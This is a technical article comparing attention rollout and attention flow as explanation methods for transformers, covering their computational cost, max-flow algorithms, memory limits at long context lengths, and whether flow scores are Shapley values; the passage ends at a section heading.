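Researchers use the name "attention flow" for two different calculations. Abnar and Zuidema compute a separate maximum flow for each token. They note that one difference between rollout and flow is whether the scores are relative to each other or independent. Metzger and colleagues interpret the method the same way, connecting their source to one token at a time. Because each token's flow can use the network's full capacity, the scores in the two-layer example can add up to 1.9 even though only 1 can leave the output position.

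The alternative is to compute one joint flow that ends on all the tokens. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, run the algorithm once on the whole graph and score each token by the amount that flows through it. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht do this by adding a super-source node connected to every position in the top row and a super-sink node connected to every input token. The new edges have capacities too large to restrict the flow.

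In a joint flow, tokens share limited capacity. In an example from Metzger and colleagues, one position attends to two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each, and the layer above attends to that position with a weight of only 0.5. Each token gets 0.5 when the flows are computed separately, but a joint flow has only 0.5 to divide between them, and the maximum-flow problem doesn't determine how to divide it.

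The difference is just as large in the two-layer example. The maximum joint flow from position 1 is 1, and one way to reach it gives the three tokens 0.7, 0 and 0.3, so token 2, which ranks first under separate flows, gets nothing. Rollout's 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20 is also a valid maximum, since it fits within the capacities and adds up to 1. A joint score therefore depends on which of many maximum flows the program returns, unless an extra rule selects one.

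Connecting a super-source to every output position also changes what the scores measure. Ford and Fulkerson noted that a problem with many sources and sinks reduces to one with a single source and sink only if any source can send flow to any sink. The joint flow therefore combines what reaches CLS with what reaches every other position, including final vectors that the classifier does not use. Connecting the super-source to CLS alone would avoid this.

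Azarkhalili and Libbrecht test a method labelled "Attention Flow", but it is a joint flow with an added rule that selects a single solution. Its capacities are attention weights averaged over the heads, with no residual term in the formula. For the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart", it spread the scores almost uniformly and failed to pick out "smart". This resembles the flattening in separate flows, but it is only indirect evidence about Abnar and Zuidema's method, which uses different capacities and solves a separate flow problem for each token.

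## Why rollout is quadratic and flow quartic in input length

Attention flow takes much more computation than rollout, and the gap widens quickly as inputs get longer. Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity as O(L·n²) for rollout and O(L²·n⁴) for flow, where L is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. They don't derive these bounds or say how many output positions the bounds cover. A count of the steps shows that both are consistent with scoring all n tokens for a single output position.

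### What the notation means

Big-O notation describes how an algorithm's work grows with the size of its input, n. An algorithm takes O(n²) time if its number of steps never exceeds some constant times n² once n is large enough. The notation omits the constant and any terms that grow more slowly, so algorithms that take 3n² steps and 500n² + 40n steps are both O(n²), or quadratic. A quartic algorithm is O(n⁴). These bounds are upper limits, so an algorithm may take far fewer steps on most inputs.

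Abnar and Zuidema gave the two bounds to show that both methods run in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Rollout adds up every path through a graph, and in a model with 12 layers and 512 tokens, 512¹¹ paths (about 6 × 10²⁹) connect an output position to any one token, far too many to list. Matrix multiplication avoids listing them by merging all the paths that meet at a position before moving on to the next layer.

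### One row of rollout or the whole matrix

To explain one output position, a program needs only one row of the rollout matrix R, which it can compute from the top layer down. In the three-layer example from the previous section, the output position has weights (0.7, 0.3, 0) in the top layer. Multiplying this row by the layer 2 matrix gives (0.51, 0.25, 0.24), the shares of the output that come from each position after layer 1. Multiplying that result by the layer 1 matrix gives the final scores, (0.36, 0.45, 0.19). Each of the two steps multiplies a row of three numbers by a 3×3 matrix, which takes nine multiplications, so the total is 18.

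With n tokens, each of the row's n new entries is a sum of n products, so a layer takes n² multiplications. The top layer takes none, because its row is the starting point. The total is (L − 1)·n², which is O(L·n²), as Abnar and Zuidema state. The same method works for models that average their final vectors instead of using a CLS token, except that every entry in the starting row is 1/n.

The whole matrix R has n rows, so computing it takes n times as much work as computing one row. With ordinary multiplication that is O(L·n³), or 54 multiplications instead of 18 in the three-token example. Abnar and Zuidema's formula for rollout multiplies whole matrices, so a program that follows it literally takes L·n³ steps, not the L·n² they state. Their bound is correct only for a program that computes one row, or a fixed number of rows.

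Faster matrix multiplication narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, point out that multiplying an n×n matrix by n vectors takes O(n³) time if an algorithm handles the vectors separately, but only O(n^2.372) if it handles them together. At that exponent, the time needed to compute the whole matrix falls to about L·n^2.372. No method for computing the whole of R can grow more slowly than matrix multiplication, because you could recover the product of a two-layer model's attention matrices from R with a few additions and subtractions. The exponent describes growth for very large n, so such an algorithm might not save time on an input of 512 tokens.

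Calculating only one row takes less computation, but it starts at the top layer, which the model computes last. The program has to store the matrices of all L layers until then. Those matrices contain L·n² numbers, even after the program averages the heads.

Working from the bottom up avoids this. The program multiplies each layer's matrix by the running product of the layers below, then discards that matrix, so it never holds more than a few n×n matrices. But this takes n³ multiplications per layer. The program can't compute only one row on the way up, because the positions the output draws on in layer 1 depend on the attention in the layers above, which haven't run yet.

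Rollout can, however, follow a single column from the bottom up. It starts with column j of the layer 1 matrix and multiplies each new layer's matrix by the current column, storing only that column between layers. This takes about n² operations per layer. The result shows how much of token j reaches each position. This is useful for tracking one suspicious word, but a heat map needs a column for every token, which brings the total back to about L·n³ operations.

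The bound for rollout also leaves out the number of heads, H. The program must average the heads before multiplying, so it reads H·L·n² weights. In a 12-layer BERT model with 12 heads per layer and 512 tokens, that is about 37.7 million weights. Computing the row then takes only about 3 million multiplications, so most of the work in one-row rollout is averaging. Since H is fixed for a given model, the total is still quadratic in n.

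### Two ways to arrive at L²·n⁴

For estimating growth, the flow network has about L·n nodes and L·n² edges. Abnar and Zuidema's bound for flow follows from these sizes in two ways:

- squaring the number of edges gives (L·n²)² = L²·n⁴
- solving n maximum-flow problems, each in time proportional to nodes × edges, gives n × (L·n) × (L·n²) = L²·n⁴

Squaring the number of edges gives a valid upper bound on the steps needed for one maximum flow, but the bound is loose because the network has far fewer nodes than edges. Each maximum flow scores only one token, so by this bound scoring all n tokens would take up to L²·n⁵ steps.

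The bound more likely comes from the calculation with n separate flows. That calculation covers every token for one output position, the same task that the L·n² bound describes for rollout. A full table of scores, with a row for every output position, would need n² flows and up to L²·n⁵ steps.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's joint flow takes less computation because it solves a different problem, one that needs only a single maximum-flow calculation. Its super-source and super-sink barely enlarge the network, so the bound for the same kind of algorithm falls to L²·n³.

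### How the bound depends on the algorithm

According to Abnar and Zuidema, any maximum-flow algorithm can compute the scores. The cost depends on which algorithm is used, and many well-known ones have much higher bounds than V × E, where V is the number of nodes and E the number of edges.

The Edmonds–Karp algorithm is the augmenting-path method that always chooses a path with the fewest edges. Yefim Dinitz published it in 1970, and Jack Edmonds and Richard Karp published it independently in 1972. It runs in O(V·E²) time because finding one path can mean searching all E edges, and the algorithm may need on the order of V·E paths.

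The number of paths is limited because every path fills at least one edge, and each edge can fill only a limited number of times. Before an edge can fill again, the node where it starts must be at least two steps farther from the source than when the edge last filled. No node can be more than V − 1 steps away, so each edge fills at most about V/2 times. In the three-layer example, the paths grow from three edges each for the first three to five for the fourth, which detours along a reverse edge.

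Andrew Goldberg and Robert Tarjan's push–relabel algorithm, from 1986, moves flow between neighbouring nodes instead of searching for complete paths. It gives every node a height and lets a node temporarily receive more flow than it passes on. The algorithm pushes this surplus along an edge with spare capacity to a neighbour one level lower. If there is no such neighbour, it raises the node until there is one. Any surplus that can't reach the sink eventually flows back to the source. The basic version takes O(V²·E) time, and a version that always picks the highest node with a surplus takes O(V²·√E).

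*Max flows in O(nm) time, or better* (Orlin, 2013) proved that maximum flow can be computed in O(V·E) time for every network. King, Rao and Tarjan had already achieved this in the 1990s for networks with many more edges than nodes, and Orlin's algorithm covered the remaining sparse networks. His algorithm was the fastest only for networks with fewer than about V^1.06 edges (Orlin and Gong, 2019, *A Fast Max Flow Algorithm*).

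Attention graphs are well above that threshold. A network with 12 layers and 512 tokens has 6,656 nodes and 3.1 million edges. The threshold for that many nodes is about 11,300 edges. The O(V·E) bound for attention flow therefore depends on King, Rao and Tarjan's algorithm. Orlin's algorithm has an extra term of about E^1.94, which for this network is nearly 200 times as large as V·E.

The table replaces V with L·n and E with L·n², then multiplies by n to cover all the tokens.

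| Algorithm | One flow | One flow in an attention graph | Flows for all n tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edmonds–Karp | V·E² | L³·n⁵ | L³·n⁶ |
| Push–relabel, basic version | V²·E | L³·n⁴ | L³·n⁵ |
| Push–relabel, highest node first | V²·√E | L^2.5·n³ | L^2.5·n⁴ |
| King, Rao and Tarjan | V·E | L²·n³ | L²·n⁴ |

Flow is therefore quartic in n only with a suitable algorithm. The better version of push–relabel also gives n⁴, with a slightly higher power of L. With Edmonds–Karp, the bound grows as n⁶.

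These bounds hold for any capacities, so they are very cautious. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht round the capacities to whole numbers, which changes the scores slightly but allows a different limit. If the smallest positive weight is 0.00002, their rule multiplies all the weights by 100,000, so the flow from one output position can't exceed 100,000. Each augmenting path adds at least 1 to the flow, so the algorithm needs at most 100,000 paths per token. The general analysis of Edmonds–Karp gives a limit on the order of V·E paths, and V·E is about 21 billion for the 12-layer network with 512 tokens.

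### What the bounds amount to

The table below applies the formulas to the "key" example, to an image model with 197 positions and to longer inputs. The flow column is based on an algorithm that takes time proportional to V·E.

| Layers | Tokens | Rollout, one row (L·n²) | Rollout, whole matrix (L·n³) | Flow, one output position (L²·n⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 294 | 2,058 | 86,436 |
| 12 | 197 | 465,708 | 92 million | 217 billion |
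| 12 | 512 | 3.1 million | 1.6 billion | 9.9 trillion |
| 12 | 1,024 | 12.6 million | 12.9 billion | 158 trillion |
| 24 | 512 | 6.3 million | 3.2 billion | 39.6 trillion |

The value for flow is the square of the value for one-row rollout, so at 12 layers and 512 tokens it is about 3.1 million times as large. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the rollout value by 4 and the flow value by 16, while doubling the number of layers multiplies them by 2 and 4. Input length therefore matters more than depth for both methods. It also varies more in practice, because a model's depth is fixed but its inputs can vary widely in length.

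The table's figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured. For rollout, they are close to the number of multiplications, because the program does the same arithmetic whatever the weights are. For flow, the formula describes the worst case and omits an unknown constant, while the actual work depends on the weights and on how soon the algorithm runs out of paths, so dividing 9.9 trillion by a processor's speed would not predict how long a flow calculation takes. The table does show how fast the limit rises with input length, and that flow could need much more computation than rollout.

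### Compared with running the model

Both methods need the model's attention weights, so it is natural to compare their computation with that of running the model. For an input of n tokens, each head uses n²·d multiplications to multiply queries by keys and another n²·d to multiply attention weights by values, where d is the number of entries in a vector.

In the 12-layer BERT model, d is 64. With 512 tokens, the two products take about 4.8 billion multiplications over all heads and layers. The feed-forward sublayers and the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values add more multiplications, but their number grows only in proportion to n.

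One-row rollout, including the averaging of heads, adds about 41 million operations, less than 1% of the 4.8 billion multiplications in the attention products. This proportion stays the same for longer inputs because both numbers grow with n². The whole rollout matrix takes 1.6 billion multiplications, a third as many as the attention products, but this number grows with n³ and reaches theirs at 1,536 tokens. For flow, the bound of 9.9 trillion is about 2,000 times the number for the attention products, and it grows with n⁴.

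There is strong evidence that exact attention cannot be computed much faster than in quadratic time. A much faster method would make rollout look expensive by comparison. In *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that no high-precision algorithm can run in truly subquadratic time, meaning O(n^(2−c)) for any fixed c above zero, if the head dimension d grows even extremely slowly with n. High precision here means that the error in every entry of the output shrinks as a power of n. The proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis.

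This hypothesis concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Trying every assignment for N variables takes about 2^N steps. The hypothesis is that no algorithm can do substantially better on all formulas whose clauses have a fixed maximum length, however large that maximum is. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and computer scientists have used it to derive limits on how fast many other problems can be solved, such as finding how many edits separate two strings.

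The hypothesis is linked to attention through a problem called maximum inner product, which is to find the largest dot product between a vector from one set of n vectors and a vector from another. Earlier work had shown that, under the hypothesis, this takes almost n² time. Attention also compares two sets of vectors, the queries and the keys, by their dot products. Gupta and colleagues showed that a truly subquadratic algorithm for attention would also solve maximum inner product fast enough to contradict the hypothesis.

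The result has exceptions. If d stays fixed while n grows, Gupta and colleagues give an algorithm that takes roughly n^(2−1/d) time. With d = 64, the exponent is 1.984. At 512 tokens, this saves a factor of only 1.1, and the formula omits logarithmic factors that could easily outweigh the saving. Many approximate methods run in linear time, but their guarantees bound an overall measure of the error rather than the error in each entry.

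The proof by Gupta and colleagues concerns a single head. A model with many heads and layers might save time by sharing work between them, just as multiplying a matrix by many vectors together is faster than multiplying it by each separately. Under the same hypothesis, Saha and colleagues ruled out any large saving of this kind. They showed that a transformer with L layers and H heads takes at least about L·H·n² time, even without feed-forward sublayers, if its vectors have at least on the order of log n entries. Computing each head separately is therefore close to optimal when the vectors are short compared with the input.

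For rollout, n² is a lower limit even without the hypothesis. Each layer has n² attention weights, any of which could affect the scores, so a program that computes exact rollout has to read them all. One-row rollout reads each weight once and does a fixed amount of arithmetic with it, so its O(H·L·n²) running time has the best possible order of growth for computing exact scores from a full set of attention matrices.

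The same argument gives flow a lower bound of only n². Its upper bound of n⁴ comes from solving n separate problems with an algorithm that takes V·E steps for each, not from Abnar and Zuidema's definition of flow. Newer algorithms take time almost proportional to the number of edges, and *FlowPrune* (2025) reduces the work by removing parts of the network before calculating flow.

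## Making attention flow cheaper, and what long inputs still cost

Researchers have left attention flow out of experiments that could have tested it because it takes so long to compute. Chefer and colleagues compared their own method with rollout on pictures and text, but called flow "much slower" and left it out "for computational reasons". One of their tests used the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 labelled pictures. For a vision transformer that cuts each picture into 196 patches, flow would have needed 196 maximum-flow calculations per picture, or nearly 10 million in all.

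Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) wanted to explain generative models with up to 30 billion parameters. In *ATMAN*, they dismissed attention flow as "unfeasible to compute" because it constructs "exhaustive graphs". The main obstacle is running a maximum-flow algorithm on the graph repeatedly, not building the graph, which holds the same averaged attention weights that rollout uses. Each generated token is also a new output to explain, so a 100-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt would need more than 100,000 flows.

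### Maximum flow in almost-linear time

Abnar and Zuidema's bound of L²·n⁴ fits an algorithm that takes V·E steps per flow, where V is the number of nodes and E the number of edges. Faster algorithms exist. Chen, Kyng and colleagues proved in *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (2022) that a maximum flow with whole-number capacities can be computed in E^(1+o(1)) · log U time, where U is the largest capacity. The o(1) term shrinks towards zero as the graph grows, so the time eventually grows more slowly than E to any fixed power above 1, such as E^1.01. Attention weights are decimals, so they must first be scaled up and rounded to whole numbers, as Azarkhalili and Libbrecht do. With a scale factor of 100,000, log U is still only about 12.

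An attention graph has L·n² edges, so computing one flow takes about L·n² steps, and computing the n flows for one output position takes about L·n³. Computing the whole rollout matrix by ordinary multiplication has the same order of growth, so attention flow does not inherently require quartic time.

Algorithms that beat the quartic bound already existed in 2020. Chen and colleagues list a 1998 result for whole-number capacities that takes about E·V^(2/3) steps per flow, or roughly n^3.67 for all n tokens. They also list an algorithm from 2020–21 that takes about E + V^1.5 steps. With 12 layers and 512 tokens, E is 3.1 million and V^1.5 is only about 540,000, so the number of edges dominates and the total for all tokens grows as n³. Chen and colleagues added a bound close to E for every graph, including those with few edges.

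Their algorithm solves a more general problem, minimum-cost flow, in which each edge also has a cost per unit of flow. To express maximum flow in this form, they add an edge from the sink back to the source with a cost of −1 and set the cost of every other edge to 0. Each unit that reaches the sink then returns to the source and lowers the total cost by 1, so minimizing the cost maximizes the flow.

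The algorithm starts with a circulation that stays strictly within every edge's capacity, then improves it in small steps. A penalty rises steeply as the flow on an edge approaches capacity. At each step, the algorithm finds a cycle that offers a large improvement relative to how close its edges are to capacity, and pushes a little flow around it. Finding the best cycle from scratch each time would be slow, so the algorithm maintains a collection of trees that each connect all the nodes. Adding one edge to a tree creates exactly one cycle, and one of these cycles is usually good enough. Few edges change much between steps, so the algorithm can repair its trees instead of rebuilding them.

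Two later papers simplify the method. *A Simpler and Faster Min-Cost Flow Solver via Min-Ratio Cycles* (Kyng, Meierhans and colleagues, 2026) takes the cycles directly from a data structure that tracks distances in a changing graph. *Maximum Flow Without the Outer IPM* (Li and Wice, 2026) removes the outer loop that adjusts the penalty. Its algorithm first computes an approximate circulation, in which the flow out of any group of nodes is at most twice the flow into it. Standard techniques convert this into a valid flow with at least 1/24 of the maximum value. Repeating the process on the remaining capacity, a number of times proportional to log E, gives the exact maximum.

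### Whether the fast algorithms are practical

A bound of E^(1+o(1)) can hide a very large factor. In a bachelor's thesis, Kavi (2024), in *Partial Implementation of Max Flow and Min Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time*, programmed parts of Chen and colleagues' algorithm and worked out the factor as

exp(C · (log E)^(7/8) · log log E)

where C is an unknown constant. With C = 1, the factor is about 3.4 trillion for the network with 12 layers and 512 tokens. A V·E algorithm multiplies E by only 6,656, the number of nodes. Kavi calculated that, with the same C, the almost-linear bound would fall below a bound of E³ for Edmonds–Karp only in graphs with more than 10^13,154,921 edges. For any graph that fits in a computer, Kavi concluded, a traditional algorithm will be faster.

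That conclusion rests on worst-case bounds and a guessed constant, and a working program has since weakened it. Schätzle, Meierhans and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Combinatorial Interior Point Method for Minimum-Cost Flow*, built the first practical solver based on the 2022 algorithm. They considered a faithful implementation hopeless, so they replaced its nested data structures with a single tree of shortest paths, which they repaired as the flow changed. They also sent flow in fixed small units because rounding errors in ordinary decimal arithmetic could break flow conservation. Their solver keeps the algorithm's main idea but has no proof that it always runs in almost-linear time.

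Schätzle and colleagues compared the new almost-linear solver with two highly tuned solvers from the LEMON software library on 12 families of test networks. Its running time scaled competitively on five families and better on two. On one family of grids, the time grew as E^1.04, against E^1.48 for LEMON. However, the new solver had larger constant factors, so better scaling did not necessarily make it faster at the sizes tested. The test families included road networks, grids and computer-vision problems, but no attention graphs, which are much more densely connected from layer to layer. With almost-linear algorithms, the time needed to compute flow need not grow as n⁴, but these algorithms are not yet a proven faster tool for attention graphs.

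### One joint flow instead of n separate flows

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's joint flow needs one calculation instead of n. An almost-linear algorithm would take about L·n² steps, but they use an older one from 2014 with a bound of about E·√V, which comes to L^1.5·n^2.5 in an attention graph.

A joint flow gives different scores from Abnar and Zuidema's separate flows, so it can't replace them, and how much time it saves depends on the hardware. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht note that optimisation problems like theirs are generally hard to solve in parallel. But separate flows don't depend on one another, so a computer with 64 processor cores could work on 64 tokens at once. According to Metzger and colleagues, the program needs to build the network only once.

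For an undirected graph, a Gomory–Hu tree compactly records the minimum cut, and therefore the maximum flow value, between every pair of nodes. Chen and colleagues' algorithm can build an approximate tree in almost-linear time. But attention graphs are directed, and ignoring the direction would let flow go down a layer and back up again, along routes that don't exist in the model.

### Measured running times

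Few published timings exist, and they cover only very short inputs. Metzger and colleagues timed flow for GPT-2, a 12-layer decoder, on the prompt "My name is John, my profession is". The calculation took 1.38 seconds for the first predicted token, 1.50 for the fourth and 2.09 for the sixth. They used NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, on a personal computer.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht timed 14 methods on "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart". The table shows a selection.

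| Method | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.123 |
| Rollout | 0.154 |
| LIME (fits a simple model around the input) | 1.462 |
| Gradients | 1.554 |
| Joint attention flow | 2.301 |
| KernelShap (estimates Shapley values from subsets of tokens) | 2.342 |
| Integrated gradients (averages gradients over many versions of the input) | 2.701 |

Flow took 15 times as long as rollout, but about as long as several established methods. Speed is a weak reason to avoid flow on a sentence this short. For a benchmark of 5,000 such sentences, flow would take a little over three hours and rollout about 13 minutes.

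These times are almost no help in estimating how long a longer input would take. The sentence has about 14 tokens, counting punctuation and BERT's two special tokens, so a 12-layer network has only 2,352 edges. Most of the 2.3 seconds may go on loading software and setting up the problem, which takes about the same time for any input. A 512-token input would have more than 1,300 times as many edges. If the whole 2.3 seconds grew in proportion to the edges, the calculation would take 51 minutes, and if it grew as n^2.5, about five hours. If most of it were fixed setup time, the total could be far lower, and one measurement isn't enough to tell which of these cases applies.

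The GPT-2 timings have the same problem, although there are three of them. The prompt has about eight tokens, and the input grew by only five between the first and last measurements. Quartic growth would have multiplied the time by about seven, but the time rose by only half. A fixed overhead of about a second would hide quartic growth at this size, so the timings don't refute the bound. A useful test would time separate flows at lengths such as 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens and report the setup time on its own.

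### Shrinking the graph

The program can remove some edges without changing any score. The source is a single node in the top row, so the top layer needs only n edges instead of n². In layer 1, only the n edges into the token under study matter. This leaves (L − 2)·n² + 2n edges, which is about 17% fewer in a 12-layer encoder. In a decoder, the causal mask has already removed almost half the edges.

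Reducing the computation further changes the scores. Metzger and colleagues suggest skipping some of the inner layers, or merging layers by averaging their attention weights. Halving the number of layers divides the L²·n⁴ bound by four. Both methods assume that heads perform the same functions from layer to layer. If they don't, skipping or merging layers removes paths that the model uses.

The three-layer example from the section on computing flow shows how much this can matter:

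| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three layers | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Layer 2 skipped | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Layers 1 and 2 averaged | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Both shortcuts move token 2 from first place to second. In the full network, much of its score comes from routes that change position in layer 2 and again in layer 1, and a network with one fewer layer has fewer such routes. This example, with three tokens and three layers, is a harsh test because each shortcut removes a third of the network. Merging two similar layers out of 24 might change the scores little, but users can check this only by computing some scores on the full graph.

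Metzger and colleagues also suggest grouping tokens, such as "predict" and "ed", into one node. Halving the number of tokens divides the bound by 16. Joining the pieces of a word loses little, because most readers want a score for the whole word, but joining whole sentences loses more. Grouping can hide real routes and also create false ones, because flow that enters a group at one position can leave it from another, even if the model never moved information between the two.

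A safer way to score a phrase is to leave the network unchanged and connect all the phrase's tokens to the sink. Metzger and colleagues' construction allows this, with one flow computation per phrase. However, the output position can send out a total flow of only 1. Any two tokens have layer 1 column sums that add up to at least 1, so every phrase of two or more tokens has the same upper limit of 1. In a deep network, most phrases could reach that limit, which would make the scores useless for ranking them.

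Pruning removes edges with small weights. Deleting an edge of capacity c lowers a maximum flow by at most c and never raises it, so the error in any score is at most the total capacity of the deleted edges. This guarantee is useful if the deleted weights add up to 0.01, but there are often many weak edges. In the earlier example with 50 tokens and uniform attention, every edge between different positions has a weight of 0.01. Deleting all weights below 0.02 would remove all of these edges, and after three layers the score of every token except the one at the output position would fall from 0.99 to zero.

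### Memory at long context lengths

With long inputs, memory can become a problem before running time does. The table shows the memory needed to store the attention weights of a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, at two bytes per weight.

| What the program stores | 1,024 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One attention matrix | 2.1 MB | 34 GB |
| One head-averaged matrix per layer | 67 MB | 1.1 TB |
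| The matrices of all heads in all layers | 2.1 GB | 35 TB |

The input in the last column is 128 times as long, so its matrices are 128², or 16,384, times as large. Deiseroth and colleagues ran their memory tests on a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory. At 131,072 tokens, that GPU could hold two of the 1,024 attention matrices.

Averaging the heads as each layer runs avoids storing the 35 TB of per-head weights. Computing rollout from the bottom layer up also avoids storing the 1.1 TB of averaged weights, although the running product still takes 34 GB. Flow has to keep all the averaged weights, because an augmenting path crosses every layer and the algorithm returns to the same edges many times. It also needs space to record how much flow each edge carries.

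### Why fused kernels do not store the weights

Models can handle inputs this long because they don't store their attention matrices either. They use fused kernels, GPU programs that carry out several steps of a calculation without writing the intermediate results to main memory. Tri Dao and colleagues introduced the best-known one for attention, FlashAttention, in 2022. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. Standard attention writes the full table of query–key scores to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to combine the value vectors. For long inputs, moving these tables takes more time than the arithmetic.

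FlashAttention loads a block of queries onto the chip and works through the keys and values block by block. A key's softmax weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the keys, which isn't complete until the last block. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running sum of the exponentials and a running total of the value vectors, each multiplied by its exponential, and divides the total by the sum only at the end.

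Suppose the exponentials for three keys are 1, 3 and 6. After two keys, the sum is 4, and the weights would be 0.25 and 0.75. The third key raises the sum to 10, so the correct weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. By then the program has overwritten the exponentials for the earlier blocks, but it only has to divide the running total by 10 to get the right output. (The real program also subtracts the largest score so far, to stop the exponentials from becoming too large.) The result is exact attention, apart from rounding, and the program never holds the finished n×n matrix in memory.

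### Scores without stored matrices

Rollout doesn't need the stored matrices either, if the program computes only one row or column. It follows from the formula that the scores match those of the usual method, apart from rounding. To get one row, the program stores the queries and keys of every layer and works down from the top layer. In each layer, it recomputes the attention weights one block at a time, multiplies them by the current row of scores, adds up the results and discards the block. It then averages over the heads and applies the residual step. With 128 entries per query and key, the queries and keys for 131,072 tokens take about 69 GB, compared with 35 TB for the matrices. The extra computation is roughly the same as for the query–key products in one run of the model.

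Columns are even easier to compute, because the calculation runs in the same direction as the model. A fused kernel returns a weighted sum of value vectors. If the program attaches one extra number to each value vector, the kernel also returns the weighted sum of those numbers. Suppose a prompt contains 20 documents and a user wants to know what share of the answer rollout assigns to each one. In layer 1, the program attaches 20 numbers to every token's value vector, with a 1 for the document that contains the token and 0 for the others. After each layer, it averages the returned numbers over the heads, applies the residual step and passes the results to the next layer. After a single run of the model, every position in the top layer has a rollout share for each document.

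Both techniques work because rollout only multiplies and adds, so the program can use each weight once and discard it. Maximum flow algorithms have to compare capacities and revise earlier choices, so they need the weights repeatedly. A program could recompute the weights for every search, but there may be thousands of searches for each token.

AtMan, a method from Deiseroth and colleagues, also avoids the matrices. It weakens one token at a time and measures how much worse the model then predicts the target text. To weaken a token, it multiplies all the attention scores for that token by 0.1 before the softmax, in every head and layer. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, so multiplying the token's key by 0.1 has the same effect, and any fused kernel can handle that. In tests with up to 1,024 tokens, AtMan used about as much memory as an ordinary run of the model, while the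 gradient-based method of Chefer and colleagues used more than twice as much and ran out of memory on larger models.

AtMan takes more time, however, because it runs the model once for every token. Explaining an image of 144 tokens took one to three seconds of computation, about ten times as long as the gradient method, although the runs can be done in parallel. An input of 131,072 tokens would need 131,072 runs. Since attention already takes quadratic time in each run, the total time grows as n³, as it does when separate flows are computed with an almost-linear algorithm. Deiseroth and colleagues reduce the number of runs by weakening whole paragraphs at once. Blocks of 1,024 tokens would reduce the number to 128, with one score per block.

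## Whether attention flow gives Shapley values

Attention flow takes more computation than rollout, which would be easier to justify if its scores had guarantees that rollout's lack. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued that they do, because attention flows are Shapley values, a well-founded way to divide credit among players who work together, while raw attention and rollout scores are not. Later researchers found a gap in the proof and offered two valid repairs, but both divide an amount of flow in the attention graph, not a change in the model's prediction.

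### Dividing credit in a small game

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in the early 1950s. A cooperative game has a set of players and a payoff function v, which gives the amount each group of players, or coalition, can earn together. To explain a model, we can treat the input tokens as the players and define the payoff v(S) as how much a class's probability rises when the model receives the tokens in S and the rest are masked.

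Suppose the input to a sentiment model is "truly great film". On its own, "great" raises the probability of a positive label by 0.30 and "truly" has no effect, but together they raise it by 0.42. Adding "film" never changes the probability.

A player's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the payoff, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. If "great" joins before "truly", "great" adds 0.30 and "truly" adds 0.12. If "truly" joins first, it adds nothing and "great" adds 0.42. Each case covers half of the six possible orders, so "great" gets 0.36, "truly" gets 0.06 and "film" gets 0.

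The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff of all the players together, here 0.42.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Null player: a player who never changes the payoff, like "film", gets zero.
- Additivity: if a payoff is the sum of two others, each player's value is the sum of its values in those two games.

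Shapley values appeal largely because they are unique once the players and the payoff are fixed. Critics of attention weights had shown that very different weights could produce the same prediction, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that this can't happen with Shapley values.

The Shapley value also handles redundancy better than leaving out one token at a time. If either of two words is enough to make the model certain, removing just one changes nothing, so both would score zero, but their Shapley values are equal and positive.

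The drawback is the amount of computation. For n players, the value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every coalition S that doesn't include i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. There are 2ⁿ coalitions, and in general each needs its own run of the model. A 14-token sentence has 16,384 coalitions, and a 50-token paragraph has about 10¹⁵. Programs usually sample random orders instead, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that the error bounds can be quite loose. They therefore wanted games whose exact Shapley values take only polynomial time to compute, and offered attention flow as one.

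### The 2021 proof

In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's game, all the players come from the same layer, such as the input tokens. Running a maximum-flow algorithm once on the whole attention graph gives a joint flow. The payoff of a coalition is the part of this flow that passes through its members.

Blocking a player removes the flow that passes through it. The algorithm doesn't run again, so the flow through the other players stays the same. If the joint flow sends 0.7 through token 1, then token 1 adds 0.7 to the value of every coalition it joins, whether it joins first or last. The average of these contributions is also 0.7, so the flow through a token is its Shapley value.

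The players have to come from one layer because the same flow passes through every row of the graph. In a 12-layer model, treating the positions in all 13 rows as players would count each unit of flow 13 times, so the values would no longer add up to the total flow.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argue that raw attention weights can't be Shapley values if some players receive more attention than others. They reason that efficiency requires the payoff to be a sum of attention weights and a player's value to be the total attention it receives. But a position's outgoing weights always sum to 1, so each position that attends to others adds exactly 1 to any coalition and has a Shapley value of 1. These equal values contradict the unequal amounts of attention received. They say a trivial extension of this argument rules out rollout.

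This argument works only for the payoff the paper chose, although the paper claims that no game would make the scores Shapley values. Any list of numbers is the list of Shapley values for some game. For the rollout scores 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20, let the payoff of a coalition be the sum of its members' scores. Each token then adds its own score to any coalition it joins, so the scores are Shapley values. Being a Shapley value is therefore informative only if the payoff is something that people want to divide.

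### A counterexample with two tokens

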